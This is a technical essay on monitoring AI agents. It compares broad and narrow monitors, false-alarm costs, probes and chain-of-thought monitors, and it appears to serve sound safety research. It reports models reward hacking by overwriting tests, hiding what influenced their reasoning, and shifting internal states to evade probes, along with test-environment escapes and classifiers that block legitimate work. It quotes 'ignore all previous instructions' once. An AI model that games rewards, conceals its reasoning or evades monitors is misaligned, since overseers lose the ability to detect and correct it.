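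Intervention tests need carefully chosen cases, because an answer that seems to change in response to a hint may have changed by chance. To address this, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling 30 responses with the hint and 30 without, and using separate responses to select the questions and to score the monitor. Otherwise the selection would favour questions where chance had exaggerated the hint's effect. Outcome tests give no result if the model never misbehaves on them. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that this happened with Google's DiffusionGemma on the outcome test that Guan and colleagues released openly.

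The score for intervention tests is called g-mean². It combines recall with two false positive rates:

g-mean² = recall × √((1 − f₁) × (1 − f₀))

Here f₁ is the false positive rate on cases where the hint was present but did not change the behaviour, and f₀ is the false positive rate on cases with no hint. A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

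Multiplying the monitor's accuracy on each group of cases and taking the square root keeps easy cases from hiding failures on hard ones. Suppose a monitor flags none of 1,000 cases without a hint, but wrongly flags 75 of 100 cases in which the model saw a hint and ignored it. The monitor is right in 93% of all cases, but its score is √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5.

Some versions of the score also adjust recall, because some of the bad behaviour would have occurred without the intervention. If a model misbehaves in 60% of cases with the intervention and 15% without it, the intervention accounts for 45/60, or 75%, of the misbehaviour. A monitor that attributes 45% of the bad cases to the intervention gets an adjusted recall of 0.45/0.75 = 0.60.

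Duzan and Stickland report that Guan and colleagues' overall score was roughly 0.7–0.8. The monitors were told what to look for, so that score is for narrow monitoring, and a broad monitor reading the same text would have a harder task. Even when the property is specified, results depend heavily on what it is. In Van Deventer and colleagues' experiments, most models scored near the maximum on the physics test but near the minimum on a test of whether a suggestion had swayed a moral judgement.

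### Flawed rewards and a general question

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested a monitor on a more general question. They gave it the stated purpose of a task, the prompt and the model's reasoning, and asked it whether the model was pursuing that purpose or a different one. They did not tell it which other purpose to expect.

The researchers trained three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, they told the model to answer within a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, they told the model to judge two responses fairly but rewarded it for preferring whichever came from a Gemini model. In the third, they told the model to write correct code but rewarded code that passed some tests and failed others. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models with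 rewards that matched the instructions.

Two scores were calculated from the monitor's answers to the same question, each using a different label to check them. The first, intervention g-mean², counts a flag as correct if the output exploited the flawed reward. The second, reward-intent g-mean², counts a flag as correct if the model had trained on the flawed reward, whether or not this output exploited it. Suppose a model trained on the flawed reward reasons that it should write faulty code, but the code is so bad that it fails every test and earns nothing. A flag on that reasoning is a false alarm under the first score but correct under the second.

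Both scores were low, with averages of 0.13 and 0.17. The models trained on flawed rewards exploited them in 87% of cases on average, and the monitor flagged only 18% of those exploits. Most of its errors were therefore misses, because the models kept reasoning about the task in the prompt while their outputs followed the reward. On the length task, a model could plan to stay within the limit and then write three times as much. On the coding task, the reasoning in some training runs shrank to short phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitor almost nothing to judge.

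Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with a stronger monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, raised the two scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. The gains came from the length and coding tasks, where the reasoning sometimes contained indirect evidence that the stronger monitor could interpret, such as a long list of topics to cover or a draft of the faulty code. On the judging task, the reasoning rarely included which company's model had written a response, and the stronger monitor caught no more exploits than the weaker one.

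A narrower prompt might have helped in the same places. A monitor told to watch for overlong answers would have had a reason to treat a long list of topics as a warning. The experiment didn't include such a prompt, and a monitor given one would have found little on the judging task.

Yan and Hewitt raised the share of exploits that the monitor flagged from 18% to 85% by changing the monitored model's reasoning instead of the monitor. They showed a language model a sample of outputs with their rewards and asked it what the reward seemed to favour. Then they repeated the training with that description added to half of the prompts, so that the monitored model learned to mention the real objective. On the judging task, however, the monitor also began to flag models trained on the correct reward.

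### What the reasoning leaves out

No wording lets a monitor find something in the reasoning that isn't there. Suppose the reasoning in misbehaving cases looks exactly like the reasoning in harmless ones. The monitor then flags the same share f of both, so its recall equals its false positive rate and its g-mean² is f × (1 − f), which can't exceed 0.25. If a share s of the misbehaving cases does leave a recognisable trace, the best possible recall is

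recall = s + (1 − s) × f

If the reasoning contains traces of misbehaviour in 16% of cases and the monitor's false positive rate is 1%, the monitor would flag about 17% of cases, whether its prompt is broad or narrow.

The 16% comes from an experiment by Duzan and Stickland. They added an irrelevant detail to a request, such as a passing remark that people had criticised an airline's labour practices, and kept the cases in which it changed the model's behaviour. Their monitor, built on GPT-5, had the advantage of being told exactly which detail to look for. In a second version, the user told the model to act on the detail and to hide that it had done so. The table shows how often the monitor detected the influence in seven reasoning models.

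| Task | Instruction to act and conceal | Detail without an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices between two options | 62% | 16% |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and poems | 68% | 57% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% in six models, 75% in Grok 3 Mini |
| Choice of a software library | 94% | 93% |

On the multiple-choice questions, the detail was that the correct answers to the worked examples were always in the same position. Most models followed this pattern without mentioning it, but models told to hide an influence often repeated those orders in their reasoning. Tests that instruct a model to misbehave secretly may therefore make monitoring look more effective than it is without such an instruction.

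Ordinary instructions from a developer can make the omission worse. When Duzan and Stickland told the models to base everyday choices on practical factors, detection fell from 16% to 5%, though the detail changed the models' choices almost as often. Detection improved when the models had to reason to be influenced. When the researchers replaced the simple remark with a chain of facts about which company owned which, detection rose from 12% to 51% on the choices they could convert to this form. The two strongest models needed chains of 15 steps and the others needed six, so more capable models may be able to keep longer chains of reasoning out of the text.

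Being swayed by a remark about an airline is a mild fault, and a model might have more need to write out a plan for theft or sabotage. For the three Claude models, the monitor also received only summaries of the reasoning. But the result distinguishes a monitor that overlooks evidence, which better wording can help, from one that never receives the evidence and needs another source. An agent that replaces `run_tests()` without explanation still leaves the new function in its file, which is one reason OpenAI's layered system checks actions as well as reasoning.

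### Reading activations instead of text

Another source is the monitored model's internal state while it reasons. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (July 2025), Chan, Yong and Bach gave openly available reasoning models harmful requests and tried to predict whether each would refuse. The reasoning was often ambiguous. One model wrote that smuggling drugs was illegal and that it shouldn't provide methods, then provided them.

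The researchers trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning and compared it with monitors that read the text, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On three sets of harmful requests to a model with 7 billion parameters, the probe scored 69, 71 and 74 out of 100, while the best text monitor on each set scored 52, 52 and 65. In a smaller test, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and a group of computer science graduate students. It could often make its prediction from the first 20 sentences of reasoning, with up to 50 still to come.

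Chan and colleagues treated the safe answer as the one to detect, so these scores measure how well each monitor recognised refusals. The probe had also trained on labelled examples from the same set of requests, while some text monitors had only instructions. Training doesn't explain the whole gap, because a text classifier trained on the same task scored lower than the probe on all three sets. The probe's advantage was less consistent on other models. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probe had the higher F1 score, but a text classifier scored 61 to the probe's 54 on a measure that covers all thresholds.

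The probe's target was also narrow: whether a model would comply with an openly harmful request. Any other target would need new labelled examples.

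## False alarms and the work they make for operators

A false alarm interrupts legitimate work if software blocks the action, and takes up a reviewer's time if a person checks the alert. When misbehaviour is rare, most alerts can be false, so the number of false alarms often limits which monitors an operator can practically run.

### Adding up the alerts of many monitors

The earlier sum for sixteen deception monitors works for any number. If k independent monitors each flag a share a of harmless exchanges, their joint false positive rate is

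1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

If twenty monitors each have a false alarm rate of 0.1% and their errors are independent, their combined rate is 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%. To keep the combined rate near 0.1%, the operator has to run each monitor at about 0.005%. At rates this low, the combined rate is almost exactly the number of monitors times the rate of each, which is also the most it can be. If all twenty monitors at 0.1% made exactly the same mistakes, the combined rate would stay at 0.1%.

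*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* describes guards that score each prompt on seven categories of harm and block it if any score passes its threshold. On 600 harmless prompts, a guard built on a small language model wrongly blocked 23 (3.8%), and one built on the text classifier DistilBERT wrongly blocked 62 (10.3%). If the seven categories contributed equally and independently, each would have a false positive rate of only about 0.6% in the small language model and 1.5% in DistilBERT.

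Both guards had a precision above 98%, but only because the test set contained nearly ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the small language model's precision would be less than 2%.

### A worked comparison

In an invented example, a service handles a million exchanges, of which ten are bad. The operator can run one broad monitor or twenty narrow ones, with thresholds that give either design a total false positive rate of 0.1%. The broad monitor catches 50% of the misbehaviour. The narrow monitors cover 60% of the misbehaviour, catch 90% of what they cover, and miss everything else.

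| | Broad monitor | Narrow monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Bad exchanges covered | 10 | 6 |
| Bad exchanges caught, on average | 5 | 5.4 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.50% | 0.54% |

With either design, reviewers read nearly 200 alerts for every real case. The narrow monitors catch slightly more, but with only ten bad exchanges, chance could easily change either count by one or two. The comparison also treats all ten cases as equally serious. The narrow design is better than the count suggests if the four cases it doesn't cover are minor, and much worse if one of them is a catastrophe.

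The narrow design breaks even when its coverage c satisfies c × 0.90 = 0.50, which gives a coverage of about 56%. If the narrow monitors also catch a share s of the misbehaviour outside their targets, the break-even coverage falls to (0.50 − s) / (0.90 − s), which is 50% when s is 10%. Nobody can measure coverage directly, because it depends on misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Past incidents are a poor guide if the builder used the same incidents to choose the targets.

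A fair comparison requires both designs to have the same total false positive rate. If the narrow monitors' recall of 90% came from tests in which each ran at a 0.1% false positive rate, twenty of them together would produce about 20,000 false alarms, not 1,000. The operator could make each threshold stricter, but recall would fall. We can estimate the drop by assuming that the scores of good and bad exchanges follow bell curves of equal width.

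| Total false positive rate | False alarms | Caught by the broad monitor | Caught by the narrow monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 2% | About 20,000 | 8.5 | 5.4 |

The broad monitor now does better at both rates. At the 0.1% rate, each narrow monitor's recall falls to 68%, and the break-even coverage rises to 73%. The narrow monitors' 5.4 catches are not directly comparable with the broad monitor's 5, because the two designs differ twentyfold in false alarms.

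### Fiction, role-play and honest replies

A broad monitor misfires when harmless behaviour resembles the general category it detects. Fiction is a problem for deception probes because stories contain false statements that nobody is supposed to believe. According to *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), Levy found in 2024 that one kind of lie detector caught most lies but also flagged much else. The detector seemed to distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. On a creative-writing service, it could flag a large share of ordinary use.

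*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* notes that an earlier deception probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies, such as a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. With role-play, the operator and the probe's builder may also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Von Klinski and colleagues would count an alert on a falsehood told in character as correct, but a games company would have no use for it. A stricter threshold doesn't help if the fictional lies score as high as the real ones.

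Probes for harmful requests also raise false alarms on harmless requests about the same topic. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes with thresholds carried over from other data blocked most of the harmless requests matched to harmful ones. Other classifiers blocked fewer but missed many harmful requests. Even the paper's reference probes blocked 9–18 of 70 harmless requests, or 13–26%. These requests were chosen to be difficult, so the figures don't estimate the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. They do show that a low rate on one set of harmless examples may not hold for people whose work is closest to the target.

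Some apparent false alarms depend on disputed labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard that flagged prompts opening with "ignore all previous instructions", whatever came next, and some innocent questions about family gatherings or romantic interest. But the paper finds that many of the guard's false positives were arguably harmful prompts that the benchmark had labelled safe, and concludes that its true false positive rate is lower than its score implies. That is plausible, but a fair correction would also recheck the prompts that the guard passed, since some of them may be safe prompts labelled harmful.

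### Misses against false alarms in AutoMonitor-Bench

AutoMonitor-Bench, which Yang and colleagues released in January 2026, measures both kinds of error for monitors with a very general instruction. It contains 1,505 pairs of responses, one misbehaving and one harmless, in three categories:

- **Safety and permission violations** (1,172 responses) include harmful answers and insecure code.
- **Sycophancy and bias** (962 responses) covers cases in which a misleading hint changed a model's answer. The researchers kept a case only if the model was right without the hint and switched to the hinted wrong answer with it.
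- **Specification gaming** (876 responses) covers the exploitation of loopholes. The prompts contained a temptation, such as a note that an automated reviewer trusts the model's own report on whether its tests passed. Two reviewers had to agree that the model had gamed the task.

Across the 22 monitoring models, those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms. The correlation was moderate (−0.54) and accounts for about 29% of the variation, so some models are better monitors than others. The table shows results for four of them when asked only whether misbehaviour was present. Each cell gives the share of misbehaving responses missed, then the share of harmless ones flagged.

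| Monitor | Safety and permissions | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |

The same instruction produced very different errors in different categories. In the safety category, three of the four models missed little but flagged 40–52% of the harmless responses. On sycophancy, they missed much more but raised fewer false alarms. An operator therefore can't assume that a broad monitor with one instruction is equally strict in every category.

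Monitors with these false positive rates would be unusable in real traffic, but the benchmark's harmless cases are hard to classify. In the gaming category, the model resists a temptation in the harmless cases, but the temptation is still in the prompt and the monitors may be reacting to it. Pramod and colleagues' monitors reacted this way to planted instructions that an agent had ignored. For the questions in the safety category, the answer labelled harmless was often the one people had preferred out of two replies to a harmful request. That answer may still have been objectionable, in which case the monitor was right to flag it.

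Changing the prompt mostly reduced one kind of error but increased the other. When Gemini had to quote evidence, it missed 7% of misbehaviour overall instead of 15%, but its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 changed in the same direction. Qwen3-14B was an exception. Having to quote evidence reduced its misses from 30% to 20% and its false alarms from 39% to 36%. When it was given labelled examples instead, its misses stayed at 30% and its false alarms fell to 29%.

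Training on one category affected false alarms as well as misses. After training on insecure code, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters flagged 3% of secure code, down from 40%. It also flagged 1% of the harmless responses in the coding part of the gaming category, down from 47%, but it missed most of the gaming there. A narrow monitor should behave this way if an operator wants to run many of them together.

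A smaller Qwen3 model trained on examples of sycophancy in question answering missed little misbehaviour in almost every category, but its narrow training data also led it to flag 64–93% of the harmless responses. A builder therefore has to measure a narrow monitor's false alarms on all the traffic it will read, including traffic unrelated to its target.

### Legitimate work close to the target

Narrow monitors raise false alarms mainly for people whose legitimate work resembles the misuse they target. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards against chemical weapons, for example, flagged harmless chemistry. Anthropic also tells customers in its *Cyber Verification Program* that its classifiers may interrupt legitimate cybersecurity work, such as analyzing malware or checking whether a vulnerability can be exploited.

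A monitor aimed at a single reported technique can still flag harmless requests. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier to block a method that Amazon researchers had used to make Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company sets such classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Because of this "safety margin", a monitor can block much more than the behaviour it is meant to stop.

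When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. In August it retrained the classifier to allow more everyday, educational and clinical questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced the number of biology requests sent to the other model by about 85%. This is good evidence that a narrower target can remove many false alarms, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful requests the classifier missed before and after the change. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model, so people working in these fields, which are closest to the target, benefited least.

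SC Media reports that in April 2026 users filed more than 30 complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refusing seemingly harmless requests. They mentioned ordinary programming, computational structural biology and teaching materials for cybersecurity. The complaints give some idea of which work false alarms disrupt, but they can't establish a false positive rate, since nobody knows how many similar requests went through or how many blocked users didn't complain.

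A narrow monitor can also misfire if its training text differs from what it monitors. *Parallax* (2026) tested a security system for agents on 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files and sending email. In its strictest setting, the system blocked 18 of them. A classifier for prompt injection caused 14 of these errors, each with a confidence of 1.00, because it had learned from the wording of injected instructions and not from agents' actions. In the default setting, which sends the actions most prone to this mistake to a more careful evaluator, the system blocked none of the 50. By the rule used for the audit of unflagged sessions, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 6%.

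### What a false alarm costs

How much false alarms disrupt work can depend on their severity grades as well as their number. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a detector of malicious skills, which are files of instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular job. It flagged 17 of 1,500 harmless files, and a rival detector flagged 11. But the rival graded all 11 as critical, while SkillGate gave 3 of its 17 a grade that would block the file. If software blocks every critical file, the rival's false alarms would interrupt developers almost four times as often. SkillGate also caught more than four times as many malicious files as the rival. Two simpler detectors, which matched security-related words, raised far more false alarms on ordinary documentation.

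Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an agent's actions against more than twenty narrow rules, such as bans on deleting cloud storage in bulk or disabling logs. A quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions. A slower check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

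A single model applies all the rules together, so its errors don't add up as they would for twenty separate monitors. They do add up over a long session. If an agent takes 200 actions that the classifier checks, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

When the system blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to proceed. Agents could rarely finish long tasks if each block ended the session. The system involves the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, which allows a much higher false positive rate than would be tolerable if a person had to deal with every alert.

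The classifier also needs the user's messages to tell which actions the user wanted. Anthropic tried a version that was given only the agent's actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Even when a rule describes an act precisely, the monitor may still have to determine whether the user authorised it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

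### What a specific alert tells a reviewer

Suppose a narrow monitor reports that an agent's file contains a new `run_tests()`. The reviewer knows which file to open and needs to check only whether the user asked for the change. If a deception probe instead gives the same session a score of 0.93, the reviewer doesn't know which statement might be false or where to look for evidence. If each alert from the narrow monitor takes two minutes to check and each alert from the probe takes fifteen, a thousand alerts would take about 33 hours with the narrow monitor and 250 hours with the probe, even if both have the same precision.

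A specific alert also helps the operator send the case to the right person. A stolen password may need someone who can cancel it immediately, while a fake test function can wait for the engineer who reviews the code. Narrow monitors make the source of recurring false alarms easier to find. If one of twenty monitors produces half of the false alarms, the operator can adjust its threshold without affecting the other nineteen.

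A monitor with a broad target can still produce specific alerts. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents has a very general target, but it gives each case a category and a severity (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). Language-model monitors can also quote the passage that caused the alert. But their explanations can mislead the reviewer if they are wrong, as Llama's were in Kezendirane's experiment.

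Probe scores on individual tokens are another way to direct a reviewer's attention. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) compares monitors with and without access to such scores. Existing deception probes gave "weak but encouraging" improvements. This suggests that the scores contain some information a monitor can't get from the text, but the comparison doesn't measure how much time they would save a human reviewer.

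People who help blocked users also need specific information about the block. Loukides, who writes about technology for O'Reilly, had used a skill every day for a couple of months when Claude Sonnet 5 refused to run it. The error message mentioned "legitimate cybersecurity work" but didn't identify what in the skill had triggered the safeguards. The skill still worked with the smaller Claude Haiku. A user who doesn't know which words or actions caused a block can't easily correct them or explain to the operator why the alert was wrong.

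### Reviewers who stop noticing

False alarms can also lower recall, because people pay less attention when nearly everything they check is harmless. Claude Code's permission prompts, which ask the user to approve individual actions, provide some evidence. Users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't accept everything automatically.

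A high approval rate could mean that most commands are safe. To test whether people were paying attention, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

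The testers were not trained safety reviewers, and they had less to lose than if they had been working on their own code. Permission prompts also appear for routine commands, whereas a monitor flags only actions that meet some threshold for suspicion. But only about one alert in 200 is real in the invented example, so reviewers would face a similarly long run of harmless cases. If they recognised 13.6% of the real alerts, they would act on fewer than one of the broad monitor's five, on average. An operator may therefore catch more misbehaviour by setting a stricter threshold and giving reviewers fewer alerts to read.

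### Keeping many monitors up to date

Each narrow monitor needs its own labelled examples, its own threshold and someone to maintain it. An operator running twenty probes on each of three models has sixty sets of weights and sixty thresholds to maintain, and every new version of a model requires twenty more of each. Text classifiers can work across models, but the operator still has to check their thresholds when a new model writes differently or when customers start using it for other tasks.

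Stricter thresholds also take more data to set. At a rate of 0.005%, an operator needs about 200,000 harmless examples to see ten false alarms, though all twenty monitors can share them. Examples of misbehaviour are harder to share, because each monitor needs cases of its own target and close look-alikes that it should not flag.

Anthropic's biology update describes a revision that took several weeks, in which the company rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted internal and external experts, made new training data, and retrained and tested the classifier. A new incident can also require another monitor. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier Anthropic built after models reached the open internet during tests. The classifier detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

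Exemptions for legitimate users have to be maintained. Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals reduces false alarms for those it admits, but it moves part of the work from reviewing alerts to reviewing applicants. The programme has three levels of access with different security requirements. Applicants have to prove who they are and describe their work, and the company aims to reply within seven business days. Approved organisations may still be blocked if an administrator has not assigned the access correctly.

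A broad monitor requires fewer definitions and thresholds, but it can be harder to repair. If it flags too much fiction, the builder can add harmless stories to its training data, but this may change how it scores everything else, so the builder has to retest the whole target. A fault in a narrow monitor usually affects only one threat.

### OpenAI's thousand alerts

OpenAI's March 2026 account of its internal coding monitor gives an idea of how much work a broad monitor creates in practice. Tarre reports that over five months the system checked tens of millions of sessions and raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations. A small team can investigate that many, about seven a day. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which employees provoked misconduct to test the system.

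Dividing the 1,000 moderate alerts by the number of sessions gives the rate of moderate alerts, which would be 0.005% if there were 20 million sessions. This isn't the false positive rate, because some of the alerts were correct, and the report doesn't give the number of false alerts or of lower-severity alerts. Recall can't be calculated either, because nobody knows how much misconduct the monitor missed. The table shows two invented monitors that would both produce 1,000 alerts in 20 million sessions.

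| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that are correct | 900 | 100 |
| Cases of misconduct missed | 100 | 9,900 |
| Recall | 90% | 1% |
| Precision | 90% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 0.0005% | 0.0045% |

OpenAI had some evidence of recall, since the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. But GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic.

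Anthropic has released a more detailed breakdown of one search for a narrow target. For eleven months, its bioweapons filters did not run on conversations with contractors who were helping to train its models. The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected conversations, about 133 million exchanges, for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and harmless uses.

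Filtering alerts by who had written each transcript removed 95% of them before anyone read them. This saved a great deal of work but relied on trusting the people involved. Anthropic acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired as a red-teamer, and staff read only 30 of the red-teaming transcripts.

Searches for a broader sign of trouble can produce far more alerts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after four incidents in which models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. At a minute each, one person would have needed about 77 working years to read them. Anthropic had Claude review them instead, and Claude found the four known incidents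 again and no others of similar or greater severity. The human workload was manageable only because Claude did nearly all the reviewing, so the result depends on how well Claude recognised misconduct.

To make such systems easier to assess, GovAI recommends that companies report how many simulated attacks reach human reviewers and how many of those the reviewers escalate. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks, later filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 70% of the attacks they receive, the whole system catches about 50%. That figure applies to real misconduct only if the simulated attacks resemble it.

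## Whether broad or narrow monitors hold up under optimisation against them

Most of the error rates given so far were measured on behaviour that did not change in response to the monitor, but the behaviour that reaches the monitor begins to change once an alert has consequences.

Optimisation pressure on a monitor has three sources. A developer may train a model to score low on its monitor, which gives the model feedback on thousands of attempts. Users who want forbidden help can keep trying different requests, but mostly learn only whether each one worked. A model may also try to avoid detection without such training, usually with no feedback. The only direct comparison of a broad monitor with a narrow one is a single coding experiment on the first kind of pressure.

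Results for one kind of pressure don't necessarily apply to another. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Gupta and Jenner trained models to evade probes. They caution that a probe that fails under this training might still work against a user's jailbreak or a model that hasn't been trained this way. A probe that survives may have done so only because the training was difficult to get right. In their experiments, probes that pooled evidence from every token of a reply held up best.

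### The opposing arguments

Optimisation against a monitor selects for behaviour that the monitor doesn't flag. If a monitor targets one trick, it will miss a close variant outside that target, and training or persistent users may find that variant. Supporters of broad monitors therefore argue that a general target leaves fewer variants uncovered.

Supporters of narrow monitors reply that a broad target has an unclear boundary. A monitor for deception has to classify exaggeration, fiction and convenient half-truths, and it may misclassify some of these consistently. A model or a user can then exploit that error repeatedly. A precise target with clean labels should leave fewer such errors within its scope.

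Both kinds of monitor can therefore have gaps. The operator of a narrow monitor can at least tell from its target what it doesn't cover, but a broad monitor's gaps are in areas its operator believes it covers.

### A general and a specific probe under training

Wong, Engels and Nanda tested monitors under the first kind of pressure in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, published in November 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning in three settings, each with a way to earn reward without doing the task properly. In the coding setting, the model could overwrite `run_tests()`. In medical chat, it could earn half the reward of a correct answer by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the third setting, it wrote short biographies and could earn extra reward for adding details, even false ones. They repeated each experiment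 ten times, mainly varying the order of the training data. In the basic version, a flagged response lost as much reward as a correct solution earned.

They compared two probes in the coding setting. The general probe was fitted to existing examples of deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance, none of which came from the coding tasks. The specific probe was fitted to responses from three unmonitored runs in which the model had started overwriting the tests. Before training, the general probe detected this cheating with an AUC of 0.84, and the specific probe with an AUC of 0.98.

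With the general probe, most runs still ended in reward hacking. The specific probe suppressed hacking in repeats of the three runs that had supplied its data and in seven new runs. To find out whether the model's internal states had also changed, the researchers scored the same responses twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's. The shift is the change between the two scores, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.58 is a shift of −0.32.

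| Probe and runs | Average shift in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Specific probe, same three runs | 0.0 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Specific probe, new runs | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
| General probe | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |

On new runs, the model's internal states moved away from the specific probe about as much as from the general one, even though the model did not start hacking. A developer who looked only at the rate of hacking would have missed this shift. If the developer then used the same probe as a runtime monitor, a threshold set before training would no longer be calibrated. Avoiding the shift required running the same training twice with the same data order, which the researchers consider impractical for most large training runs.

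The probes differed in more than the breadth of their targets. The specific probe's examples came from the monitored model and the same kind of task, and some of its problems also appeared in the training it monitored. Wong and colleagues tested it only on problems of medium difficulty, and easier problems reduce hacking even without a monitor. All unmonitored runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest. A general deception probe trained on this model's own coding responses would help show how much the narrow target contributed. The experiments covered only one small model, which wrote no chain of thought.

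### An exact label that was too narrow

Another experiment from the same work supports broad targets. The researchers replaced the monitor with perfectly accurate labels and excluded every response labelled as a reward hack from the learning step. The model still learned to hack in four of the ten runs.

The label counted an overwritten test as a hack only if the submission passed the fake test and failed the real one. Responses that overwrote the test but solved the problem anyway, or overwrote it and still failed, stayed in the training, so the model kept learning to overwrite tests. Jiang and colleagues' probes had a similar gap when their labels covered successful shortcuts but not attempts.

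Because the labels contained no errors, more accurate labelling could not have helped. A target that included every overwrite would have covered the missing cases while still being far narrower than deception. The failure also depended on how the researchers used the labels. Leaving a response out does not penalise the model for it, so nothing discouraged the related behaviour.

### Random errors and patterned errors

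Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with random errors to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. They randomly reversed some of the correct labels to produce monitors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. The 90% and 70% simulated monitors matched or beat realistic monitors that were at least as accurate before training, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

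At 90% accuracy, the rewards explain why. Code that compiled earned 0.5, passing the tests earned 3, and a flag cost 3. The model solved about 35% of the problems it attempted honestly, so the average rewards were

cheating: 0.5 + 3 − 0.90 × 3 = 0.80

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.10 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work therefore earned a higher expected reward than cheating, and the model could not raise cheating's 0.80 by cheating differently, because every cheat had the same 90% chance of being flagged. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.40 for cheating and 0.65 for honest work. The 70% monitor did well only in comparison with the realistic monitors, whose accuracy, unlike that of the simulated monitors, could fall during training.

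Suppose, as an invented example, that a monitor catches every cheat of one kind and misses every cheat of another. The missed kind makes up 10% of cheating at the start, so the monitor's recall is 90%. A flagged cheat gets a reward of 0.5 and a missed one gets 3.5, so training makes the missed kind more common. If the ratio of missed to caught cheats doubles in each round of training, it rises from 1:9 to 32:9 after five rounds, and recall falls to 22%. After ten rounds, recall is below 1%. A monitor that missed a random 10% of cheats would still have a recall of 90%, whichever kind became common.

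Optimisation can exploit systematic errors, and both designs can have them. A narrow monitor always misses misbehaviour outside its target, while a broad one may make systematic mistakes near its boundary. Builders can't make a real monitor's errors random, but they can combine monitors that make different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring*, for example, reports that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, and that probes withstood attacks better.

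Adding a second text monitor may help less. In Wong and colleagues' work, training a model against one language-model judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43% and that of three other judges, not used in training, by 30–34%.

### Why accuracy measured beforehand can mislead

A pre-deployment test weights each of a monitor's errors by how common the misclassified behaviour is at the time. Optimisation against the monitor changes how common each behaviour is, so two monitors with the same test score can later perform very differently.

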